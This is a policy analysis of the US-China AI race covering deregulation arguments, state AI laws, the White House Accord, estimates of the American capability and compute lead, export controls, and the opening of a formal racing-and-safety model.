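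R1 can hardly have caused the repeal, because DeepSeek released it on the same day. China had already gone further in regulating AI. Its binding rules on generative AI had been in force for 17 months and required companies to register their algorithms and pass security assessments.

Three days after the repeal, Trump ordered his staff to write an AI plan that would "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The plan they published in July promised to remove regulatory barriers, speed up data-centre construction, discourage state regulation and buy more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon. OpenAI and Google had asked for most of this in their submissions in March. The submissions may not have changed anyone's mind, because some of the officials came from the same circle of companies and investors and may already have agreed with them. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser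 on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another senior appointee, had been a managing director at Scale AI.

Trump's advisers also changed what winning meant. Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and if AGI is not close, denying China chips matters less. Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Biden's officials had cited the race as a reason to keep such chips out of China.

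### Mutually assured deregulation

Abiri's paper "Mutually Assured Deregulation" calls the bargain behind these decisions the "Regulation Sacrifice". A government gives up safety rules now to move faster, expecting speed to produce a lead and the lead to let it write the rules later. The problem is that its rival can reason the same way. If Washington drops a testing requirement because Beijing might get ahead, Beijing faces a less constrained competitor and has a reason to drop a requirement of its own. Washington can then cite that decision to justify dropping another. In the end, neither has gained on the other and both have less safe AI. The paper's title plays on mutually assured destruction, the Cold War idea that two nuclear powers could each destroy the other no matter who attacked first.

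The sacrifice is worth making only if the lead lasts, rules slow companies down significantly, and speed without rules makes the country safer. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. He argues against the first by pointing to how quickly rivals catch up.

For the second, he relies heavily on research into environmental law, including a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found that green rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner inventions. This research is only an analogy for AI, because a carmaker has years to redesign an engine, while a safety test that delays a model by two months could make an AI company miss a whole product cycle. The effect also depends heavily on the rule, since publishing a safety plan burdens a company far less than waiting for a licence.

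Abiri is more convincing on security. The rules he wants to keep include checks on who orders synthetic DNA and tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. A country that abolishes them becomes easier for both terrorists and China to attack, and a lead of a few months in AI doesn't compensate for that.

It is unclear whether both countries are deregulating, though the American side is well documented. Announcing a hearing in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. In the same speech, he warned that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance.

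Abiri's main evidence from China is the Interim Measures for generative AI, rules the government issued in July 2023. An earlier draft had required every provider to get a licence in advance and to guarantee that its output was true, but the final version dropped both requirements. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Abiri connects the leniency to speeches in which Chinese leaders describe AI as a contest between powers.

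The timing fits Abiri's theory badly. In July 2023 Biden was persuading American companies to accept voluntary safety promises, so Beijing had no American deregulation to answer. A simpler explanation is that Chinese officials wanted their own industry to grow and saw that no company could guarantee the truth of everything a chatbot writes. Abiri concedes that his evidence about China is circumstantial, because Beijing holds no open hearings on its rules.

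Transformer reports more direct evidence, though it is only one secondhand remark. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its plan. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. That is the mechanism Abiri has in mind. So far the United States has loosened federal rules, citing China, while China softened a draft in 2023 and kept the rest.

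### State laws and the limits of the argument

American legislators have kept regulating AI despite the China argument. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), an industry association counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law.

The race argument had its clearest test in Congress in 2025. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters of the ban warned that America would lose the AI race to China without it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. The race was the supporters' main public argument, and it persuaded almost no senators, though senators also had other reasons to object, such as protecting their own states' powers.

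In California, Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047 would let China take the lead, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. The legislature passed a narrower law, SB 53, the next year. New York passed its RAISE Act and Illinois passed SB 315. Anthropic has told Washington that China must not win, but it still supported all three measures, as Amodei pointed out in a June 2026 essay.

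The bills that passed mostly require less than the bill that failed. They require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires audits. Lobbying may have weakened these laws, but the China argument was only part of that lobbying. For example, when the industry association asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, which he then signed, it warned of "a fragmented regulatory environment", a complaint about paperwork.

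After losing in the Senate, the White House tried to override the states without Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and he made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Such pressure can work, as Colorado shows. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the state's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker one based on notices to consumers. EPIC, a privacy group, complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

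Two members of Congress have since taken the opposite approach. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers who use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, a threshold meant to include only the largest. It would have barred states from adding requirements for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

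In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote. Trahan then announced a version that would keep stricter state laws in force, but Obernolte has not yet endorsed it.

Not all Republicans outside Washington accept the argument for a single light rule. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Governors of both parties asked Congress that month to leave them authority over consumers, workers and children.

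### Trump's refusal to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Trump responded the next day. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) describes a less absolute position than his slogan, "whoever wins AI wins", suggests. He accepted that AI needed some regulation, but named none, and said that winning would itself help with the risks. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces".

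Trump hardened his position within a day. He wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. In a live phone call with Huang, who was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles, Trump called the fear of a robot takeover a hoax, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

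Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, made a more careful case. He accused Amodei of regulatory capture, in which a leading company asks for rules its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. He added that companies worried about their unreleased models were free to slow down on their own, and had good reason to, since a damaging cyberattack would expose them to enormous lawsuits. But Amodei had asked for coordination because a company that slows down alone loses customers to the others, a problem Sacks's argument ignores.

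Others in the administration were friendlier. The Business Times' *‘Whoever wins AI wins’* reports that Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, called Amodei's proposals "actually pretty sensible" on the day of the president's remarks in Ireland.

Trump also said the government needed no new law to control AI companies. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he wrote. His administration had used some of that power in June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Because the company couldn't reliably separate its users by nationality, it switched the models off for everyone. No state law had restricted an American AI company so severely. Fear of losing to China has made this White House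 hostile to general rules, but it still intervenes when it chooses.

### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had told federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, particularly for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and to make sure the models don't break into other computer systems. Each also promised to have an internal team and an independent outside auditor check that this monitoring works, and to have an independent board committee receive the reports and see that problems get fixed.

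Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026), but it isn't legally binding. The signatories say only that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Amodei signed it and called it "a start". Sacks wrote that, thanks to Trump, the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

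The omissions matter more than the lack of legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor and no agreed method of testing, so each company can choose who examines it and how. The auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four promises requires the company to tell the government or the public what the auditor finds. The promises also don't limit how fast a company may train its next model or specify a result bad enough to stop a release, so a company could keep all four and still release a model that its auditor thought dangerous.

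The accord has had some practical effect. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December and set dates. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim to" meet by that January date too. If the companies publish the auditors' findings, outsiders will be able to judge whether the audits are useful.

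The accord could also create antitrust problems. Its signatories promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, and competitors who meet to agree on how they will operate can break antitrust law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. Because the accord is voluntary, it can't protect the signatories' cooperation as a statute could.

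Washington may go further. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under the intelligence director Jay Clayton, has 120 days from early October to report on the risks of AI. It is due to consider whether companies should have to report security breaches to the government, as well as the dangers of too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

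### Whether China is running the same race

The American argument assumes that China is pursuing the same goal. Transformer's sources think the West is largely projecting its own goal onto China. China's "AI+" initiative, which Transformer calls the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI to every industry to raise growth and help the country cope with an ageing population, much as the 2015 "Internet+" plan tried to spread the internet. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which many countries can have at once.

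China's latest Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is noncommittal, and the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. Prominent Chinese scientists disagree with the American view that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed general AI institute in Beijing, believes AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world.

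Transformer also looks at what the Chinese government has done, which is better evidence than the government's publications. Beijing has made no concerted effort to gather the country's scarce computing power in one place, as a state programme to build AGI would require. But Washington hasn't done that either, and Chinese companies could race without such an effort, just as American companies do.

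Transformer gives too little weight to the stated aims of Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief said AGI is now the company's primary objective. Transformer replies that the Chinese companies spend far less, comparing the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft put into OpenAI. But Zhipu is a startup, and the comparison leaves out giants such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

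People who think Beijing seeks leadership in AI can also quote its leaders. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that China should "occupy the high ground in critical and core AI technologies." In April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. Gao Wen, a leading computer scientist, described AI in the party's newspaper as a commanding height in the competition between major powers. Together with the 2017 plan's goal for 2030, these statements amount to an open bid for leadership.

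Both readings can be correct, because leading in AI and being first to superintelligence are different aims. Public evidence strongly suggests that Beijing wants to lead the AI industry and stop depending on American chips. There is little public evidence that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence, though it could have a secret programme that its Five-Year Plans don't mention. American politicians who want to drop a safety rule because China is about to build superintelligence need evidence of such a race, but they usually cite evidence of China's industrial ambitions.

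China's AI regulations suggest that its government won't sacrifice everything for speed. The 2023 measures kept their mandatory security assessments, but they have two large safety gaps. Much of their content protects the party's control over speech, which does nothing to stop a model from escaping its developers' control. They also apply only to products offered to the public, so they would not cover a company that trained a very dangerous model and used it only internally. American politicians who say that China has no rules are wrong, but China's rules would not necessarily slow a company trying to build AGI.

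Beijing's international proposals combine safety concerns with objections to American power. At the UN Security Council in July 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun urged states not to use AI to seek military hegemony, and accused "a certain developed country" of forming exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' technology. In his 2025 speech, Xi both called for better chips and warned of AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges". Chinese leaders may sincerely want international rules and also want rules that weaken export controls, and an American negotiator would have to find out which they want more.

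### Chinese replies to Amodei

Chinese officials and academics objected to Amodei's proposals mostly because of what he attached to them, especially the request to keep advanced chips from China. China's foreign ministry responded to his September essay by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and calling for AI that is open to all, according to Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'*. The state-run Global Times was blunter, accusing Amodei of wanting to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" and exclude China from governing AI, in a passage quoted by the newsletter writer Alberto.

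Two researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, Yao Xu and Guo Borui, had already given a fuller answer to his June essay, which included a similar call for chip controls. In *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), they argue that mandatory testing would put little burden on Anthropic, which already tests its models, but a heavier one on startups, universities and open-source developers. Sacks, on the American side, makes almost the same accusation.

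They also note that Amodei asked for a ban on the *domestic* use of fully autonomous weapons. They write that the limit would apply everywhere if he were concerned with the safety of humanity. To a Chinese reader, the domestic limit suggests that only Americans need protection from such weapons.

Yao and Guo's point about weapons is hard to answer. Their point about motive has the same weakness as when Americans make it, because a rule can be good for both Anthropic and the public. They concede this when they write that the testing proposal would help address technical risks. The Commerce Department's order, which applied export controls to Anthropic, came the day after Amodei called for tighter export controls on China. Yao and Guo's article appeared three days after the order and treated it as a lesson for any company that joins its government's struggle against a rival.

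## How large the American lead is

According to most estimates from 2026, the best American models are four to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The United States also has several times as much compute as China, and that gap is probably growing. The exact numbers depend heavily on which models, tests and chips people count.

### How a score becomes a number of months

To measure the lead, researchers usually take the best Chinese model's test score, find out when an American model first did as well, and count the months in between. They need a test that stays useful for years, but most benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) become too easy within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

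The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that also lets examiners compare pupils who sat different exams. Each AI model has an unknown capability. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability needed to score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))). A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results, so a model can get an index score without taking every test. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has 150 points on this scale. Epoch AI calculates that the best American models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024.

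Here is a calculation using scores that Epoch AI published in 2026:

1. Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max on 19 May 2026. It scored 153.19, the highest of any Chinese model at the time.
2. The first American model to score that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.43. Google released it on 18 November 2025.
3. The Chinese model was therefore six months behind.

Epoch AI's own rule gives a slightly smaller gap. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal, and counts from the last day when the best American model was no better than the Chinese one. Gemini 3 Pro was 0.24 points ahead of Qwen3.7-Max, so the two count as equal. The gap is therefore measured from 11 December, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.72 points, and comes to a little over five months.

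The scores are also uncertain. Qwen3.7-Max's score could plausibly be anywhere from 150.76 to 160.42, and a model at the top of that range would be about as good as GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released less than a month earlier. But the ranges for American models are just as wide and skewed in the same direction, so the American and Chinese scores probably share much of their error, and the true gap is unlikely to be that small.

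Both calculations are backward-looking. A government that wants to know how long its current advantage will last must forecast when China will match today's best American model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) made such a forecast for Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The Chinese trend would reach Mythos's estimated score in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a plausible range of about nine to 14 months. That is roughly twice the backward-looking gap at the time, because Mythos was a large jump.

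### The estimates side by side

In the spring of 2026, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. It found the model about level with GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek had claimed rough parity with much newer American models.

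Britain's AI Security Institute compared open-weight Chinese models with older closed ones on cyber tasks. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025 and had since shrunk. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch's Barry made a similar comparison using GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August.

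Some analysts compare scores without converting the difference into time. Stanford University's annual AI Index does this, in figures reported by Caixin Global (2026), and so does Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service that uses the public benchmark LiveBench. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's June figure, and Inc. Russia gives a later one. Dan Wang, now at the Hoover Institution, gave his own estimate in The Freedom Frequency after the November elections but did not explain how he reached it.

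| Source | Date | American lead | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Best models from each country, general index |
| Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Open-weight models from any country against closed ones, general index |
| CAISI | Spring 2026 | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subject areas |
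| Stanford's AI Index | April 2026 | 2.7% | Performance of the top models |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | Kimi K3, with an unofficial score on Epoch's index |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Chinese open-weight models, cyber tasks only |
| Barry | August 2026 or later | 6 to 7 months | GLM-5.3, cyber tasks only |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | September 2026 | About 3% | LiveBench scores |
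| Dan Wang | November 2026 | 6 to 9 months | Expert judgement |

CAISI's figure depends on its choice of Chinese model. CAISI called DeepSeek's V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model so far, and its score of 149.73 on Epoch's index also puts it about level with GPT-5. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored 151.41 on the same index, which by Epoch's rule puts China only about five months behind. The two scores differ by less than two points, well within the margin of error, but the choice between them changes the lead by three months because American progress comes in jumps, and a slightly higher score can match a much newer American model.

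The open-weight comparisons leave out Alibaba's best closed models. That mattered little while nearly every leading Chinese model was open, but it matters more now that Alibaba keeps Qwen4-Max closed. Most of the estimates also predate Qwen4-Max and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Why the gap can close while China stays behind

A Chinese model first beat GPT-4 on Epoch's index in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. The best model on the index was American throughout Epoch's comparison, which ends in December 2025. By the middle of 2026, China's lag had narrowed to an estimated gap of about five months.

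The gap also varies within a year, growing by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears and then dropping. On 15 July 2026 Qwen3.7-Max still had the highest Chinese score in Epoch's table, and the gap had grown to about seven months. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced the next day, cut it to about five. Headlines such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the drop that week. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) said the lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks". (Chow disclosed that Alibaba owns his newspaper, the South China Morning Post.) *As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that by September Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth in one widely used ranking as American companies released newer models.

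Different tests also give different gaps for the same model. On the index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. That index gives 58% of its weight to agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) and short programming problems, which scaling01 considers a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability. Kimi K3 beat every American model at designing web pages, but it did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Moonshot AI itself wrote in *Kimi K3* that its model "still trails" Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

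Percentage differences in score make the lead look even smaller. In September DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model, a difference of about 3%, but DeepSeek missed about 14% more points. Scores also bunch together near the top of any test, so a shrinking percentage gap may partly mean the test has become too easy.

If American progress speeds up, a lead can grow in capability but shrink when measured in months. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by eight points on Epoch's index this year, or about seven months of progress at the usual 14 points a year. But the best American score rose by nearly eight points in the five months after Gemini 3 Pro, so the gap was only about four months.

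Public tests may understate the lead, because companies don't release everything they build. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos from 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks longer safety testing in America could hide about another month of the lead. On the whole, the evidence supports an American lead of several months in general ability and near-parity in some kinds of programming.

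### The gap in compute

Huawei is China's best-known maker of AI chips. Without naming the analysts in its text, Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans that projected Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures compare the total processing performance of the chips each company was expected to make in a year, not the computing power already running in each country. They leave out Google's and Amazon's chips and those of other Chinese makers. Huawei's percentage could halve even if its production grew, because Nvidia's could grow faster.

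Wang estimates that the United States as a whole has about seven times China's compute capacity. Anthropic cites another unnamed study, which forecasts a ratio of about 11 if Washington tightens its restrictions.

China could have a seventh of America's compute even if Huawei makes only 4% of what Nvidia does. Much of China's compute would then have to come from other sources, such as other Chinese chipmakers, older stock and imported American chips.

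Other estimates are hard to reconcile. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that companies made far more of them, "likely by two orders of magnitude". He cited testimony by Commerce Department officials. Together, those numbers imply a ratio of about 400 in new production, while Anthropic gave a ratio of 25 for Nvidia and Huawei five months later. The comparisons cover different companies and years, but that can hardly explain a sixteenfold difference. The American advantage in chips is large on all of these estimates, but its exact size is not settled.

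A compute ratio is also a poor guide to how many months ahead a country's models are. Epoch estimates that China's DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10^24 calculations to train V4 Pro, about a seventh of Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5. V4 Pro matched GPT-5 eight months later. A follower can reproduce a result with much less compute once better methods exist, but it still needs chips to run experiments and serve customers.

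### How Chinese companies stay close

Part of the answer is good engineering, which outsiders can check because Chinese companies publish many of their models. The companies also look for ways to use less hardware. Inc. Russia reports that DeepSeek claims V4.1 Flash needs only a quarter as much fast memory as its predecessor to keep track of a conversation. Anthropic, an American competitor, calls the talent in Chinese laboratories "world-class".

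There is good evidence that chips are being smuggled into China, but less evidence of how many. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. The charges have not yet been proved in court. Anthropic also cites American government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips.

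Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres, with chips that Nvidia could not sell to them in China. Anthropic calls this evasive, but it also says that American law covered the sale of chips and not remote access to them, so the practice was legal.

American competitors have the most influence over what the public knows when the subject is distillation. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers, and OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. Outsiders can't inspect the companies' account records. But on 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency also said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models, according to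 The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Anthropic also cites an article in a state-owned Chinese outlet, and a former ByteDance researcher who described distillation as a shortcut that saves Chinese companies from collecting their own data.

Large-scale distillation therefore very likely happens, but nobody has shown how much of China's progress depends on it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks it clearly helped Moonshot but was "nothing close to the whole story", and notes that Kimi K3's unofficial index score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend. Scaling01 found that Chinese models had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025. Distillation could help explain this, but catching up is also easier than leading, and Chinese developers may have concentrated on the skills that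 popular tests measure. Anthropic's claim that China has stayed close only through talent, loopholes and distillation leaves out the possibility that it would have stayed nearly as close without distillation.

### What export controls have achieved

The US government bars the sale of some chips to China and licenses others. By December 2025 the Trump administration had ruled out selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips there. That month Chhabra asked senators to block sales of the older H200 to China as well, without success. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and it can't legally sell them to China. Anthropic says loopholes remain for the sale and maintenance of an older kind of machine.

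In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to restrict remote access to rented chips, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported on 27 November that Washington had since tightened its rules on renting chips abroad. He thought this, together with American defences against distillation, could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

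The best evidence that the controls hurt Chinese companies comes from the companies themselves. Their executives call the shortage of compute a chief constraint and blame the controls for it. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company described the effect of getting American chips as "huge, really huge". These remarks reach English readers largely through Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, but they are consistent with DeepSeek's rationing of access for free users. Wang used to think that China was better placed in the long run, but changed his mind in 2026, mainly because the compute gap kept widening. He expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to come close to the best American ones.

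Critics can answer that the controls have not lengthened America's lead. According to Chow, some experts put America three years or more ahead when the controls began in 2022. By Epoch's measure, the gap has since shrunk to a few months. The controls may also have encouraged China to build its own supply of chips. DeepSeek announced in September 2026 that it was working with Huawei on software for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Alibaba is training its next model on chips of its own. Anthropic replies that Beijing began investing heavily in chipmaking years before the controls. That is true, but the controls could still have given private Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy domestic chips.

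Beijing has made the effect of American export controls harder to measure by restricting purchases of Nvidia's chips, because it wants Chinese laboratories to use domestic ones. Part of the shortage is therefore Beijing's own choice, and Chinese companies might not be free to buy all the chips on offer even if Washington allowed more sales.

Chhabra told senators that the right question was where the United States would be without the controls. Nobody can observe that. The controls have very probably reduced the number of good chips in China, and they may have kept the gap between American and Chinese models from closing completely. But there is no reliable estimate of how many months they have added to the American lead, and there is little evidence so far that they can extend it to two years.

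### Talent, electricity and data

Many people in Washington believe China has other advantages that will soon outweigh its chip shortage. Qian reviewed six of these beliefs, about talent, electricity, data, commercial success, open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy. She thinks people often mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. She was asking what would matter during a temporary slowdown, which is a narrower question than who will lead in ten years.

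On talent, she points out that of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Researchers from China made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones and can offer less compute for experiments. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had only a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.

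Other figures are worse for America. SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* cites Stanford research showing that the number of AI researchers and engineers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, with an 80% drop in 2025 alone. Chhabra notes that China produces far more graduates in science and engineering, and depends less on foreigners. The Stanford figures don't contradict Qian's, because they count new arrivals and hers describe people who had already settled in America. If the fall continues, it will affect the United States over years, probably too slowly to change who leads in 2027.

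China has a very large advantage in electricity. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, compared with 54 in the United States, according to SAN. Chhabra says that China keeps at least 80% more capacity than it needs, while American regional grids typically keep a margin of 15%. But Qian points out that power is little use without chips, which limits China's advantage. America has the chips but needs data centres with enough power to run them. Wang notes that candidates who campaigned against data centres won Senate or governors' races in states including Texas and Ohio in November 2026. If local opposition slows American construction for several years, limited access to electricity could hold back the growth of American compute and start to narrow the gap with China.

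China's supposed advantage in data is the weakest of the three. Developers mostly need data other than the records China's government collects by watching its citizens. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, and Chinese apps such as WeChat keep their content closed to outsiders, including other Chinese AI companies. Laboratories in both countries therefore begin with much the same Western text. Post-training, the later stage in which a model learns particular skills, needs specialised exercises more than raw text. Qian reports that the research company SemiAnalysis estimates OpenAI and Anthropic used about 5% of their combined compute on post-training in early 2024, and projects 55% by late 2026. Chinese suppliers of these exercises are at a very early stage.

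### Adoption and open-weight models

China has a stronger claim to lead in using AI, though the evidence is hard to compare. In a Stanford survey that Wang cites, 84% of Chinese people were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. Chhabra warns that China's manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's, so they could get more out of powerful AI once they had it. Neither figure measures current AI use, and nobody has yet published a count of AI use at work based on the same questions in both countries.

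Open-weight models are China's clearest success abroad. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich. The American company Cursor built its own programming model on a Chinese one. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that America, which has bet on frontier models, could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative. Anthropic counters that businesses still use Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier ones.

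The price advantage of Chinese models is shrinking at the top. In tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), Kimi K3 costs $0.94 per task, almost as much as GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04. Chinese models some way behind the frontier are much cheaper, with DeepSeek V4 Pro costing $0.04 per task. China can win a lot of business with such models without narrowing the American lead.

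## What formal models say about racing and safety

Economists and mathematicians build simplified models of the AI race, in which every competitor wants to win and also to avoid a disaster, and calculate what each would do. They rely on models because nobody can rerun the real race with a longer American lead, or with one company fewer, to see whether the winner would be more careful. The models bear on two claims in the case for staying ahead, that a lead gives its holder room for safety and that a close race takes that room away.

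### Leads and enmity

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a model that later modellers still cite, and a journal published it in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and three quantities decide the outcome:

- Capability is how good a team is at building AI.
- Safety level runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). It is also the probability that the winner's AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.
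- Enmity is how bad it is for a team if a rival wins. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 minus the enmity if a rival succeeds. At enmity 0 a team doesn't care who wins. At enmity 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Precautions cost speed. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

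Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by D, the enmity is e, and the leader chooses a safety level s. How careful the leader can afford to be depends on what the follower would do:

1. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. It then wins, with an expected payoff of about s − D.
2. If the follower lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower's expected payoff is s × (1 − e).
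3. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as s − D is no greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as D/e, or complete safety if its lead (D) is at least as large as the enmity (e). If the leader chose a higher level, the follower would do better by taking more risk to try to win.

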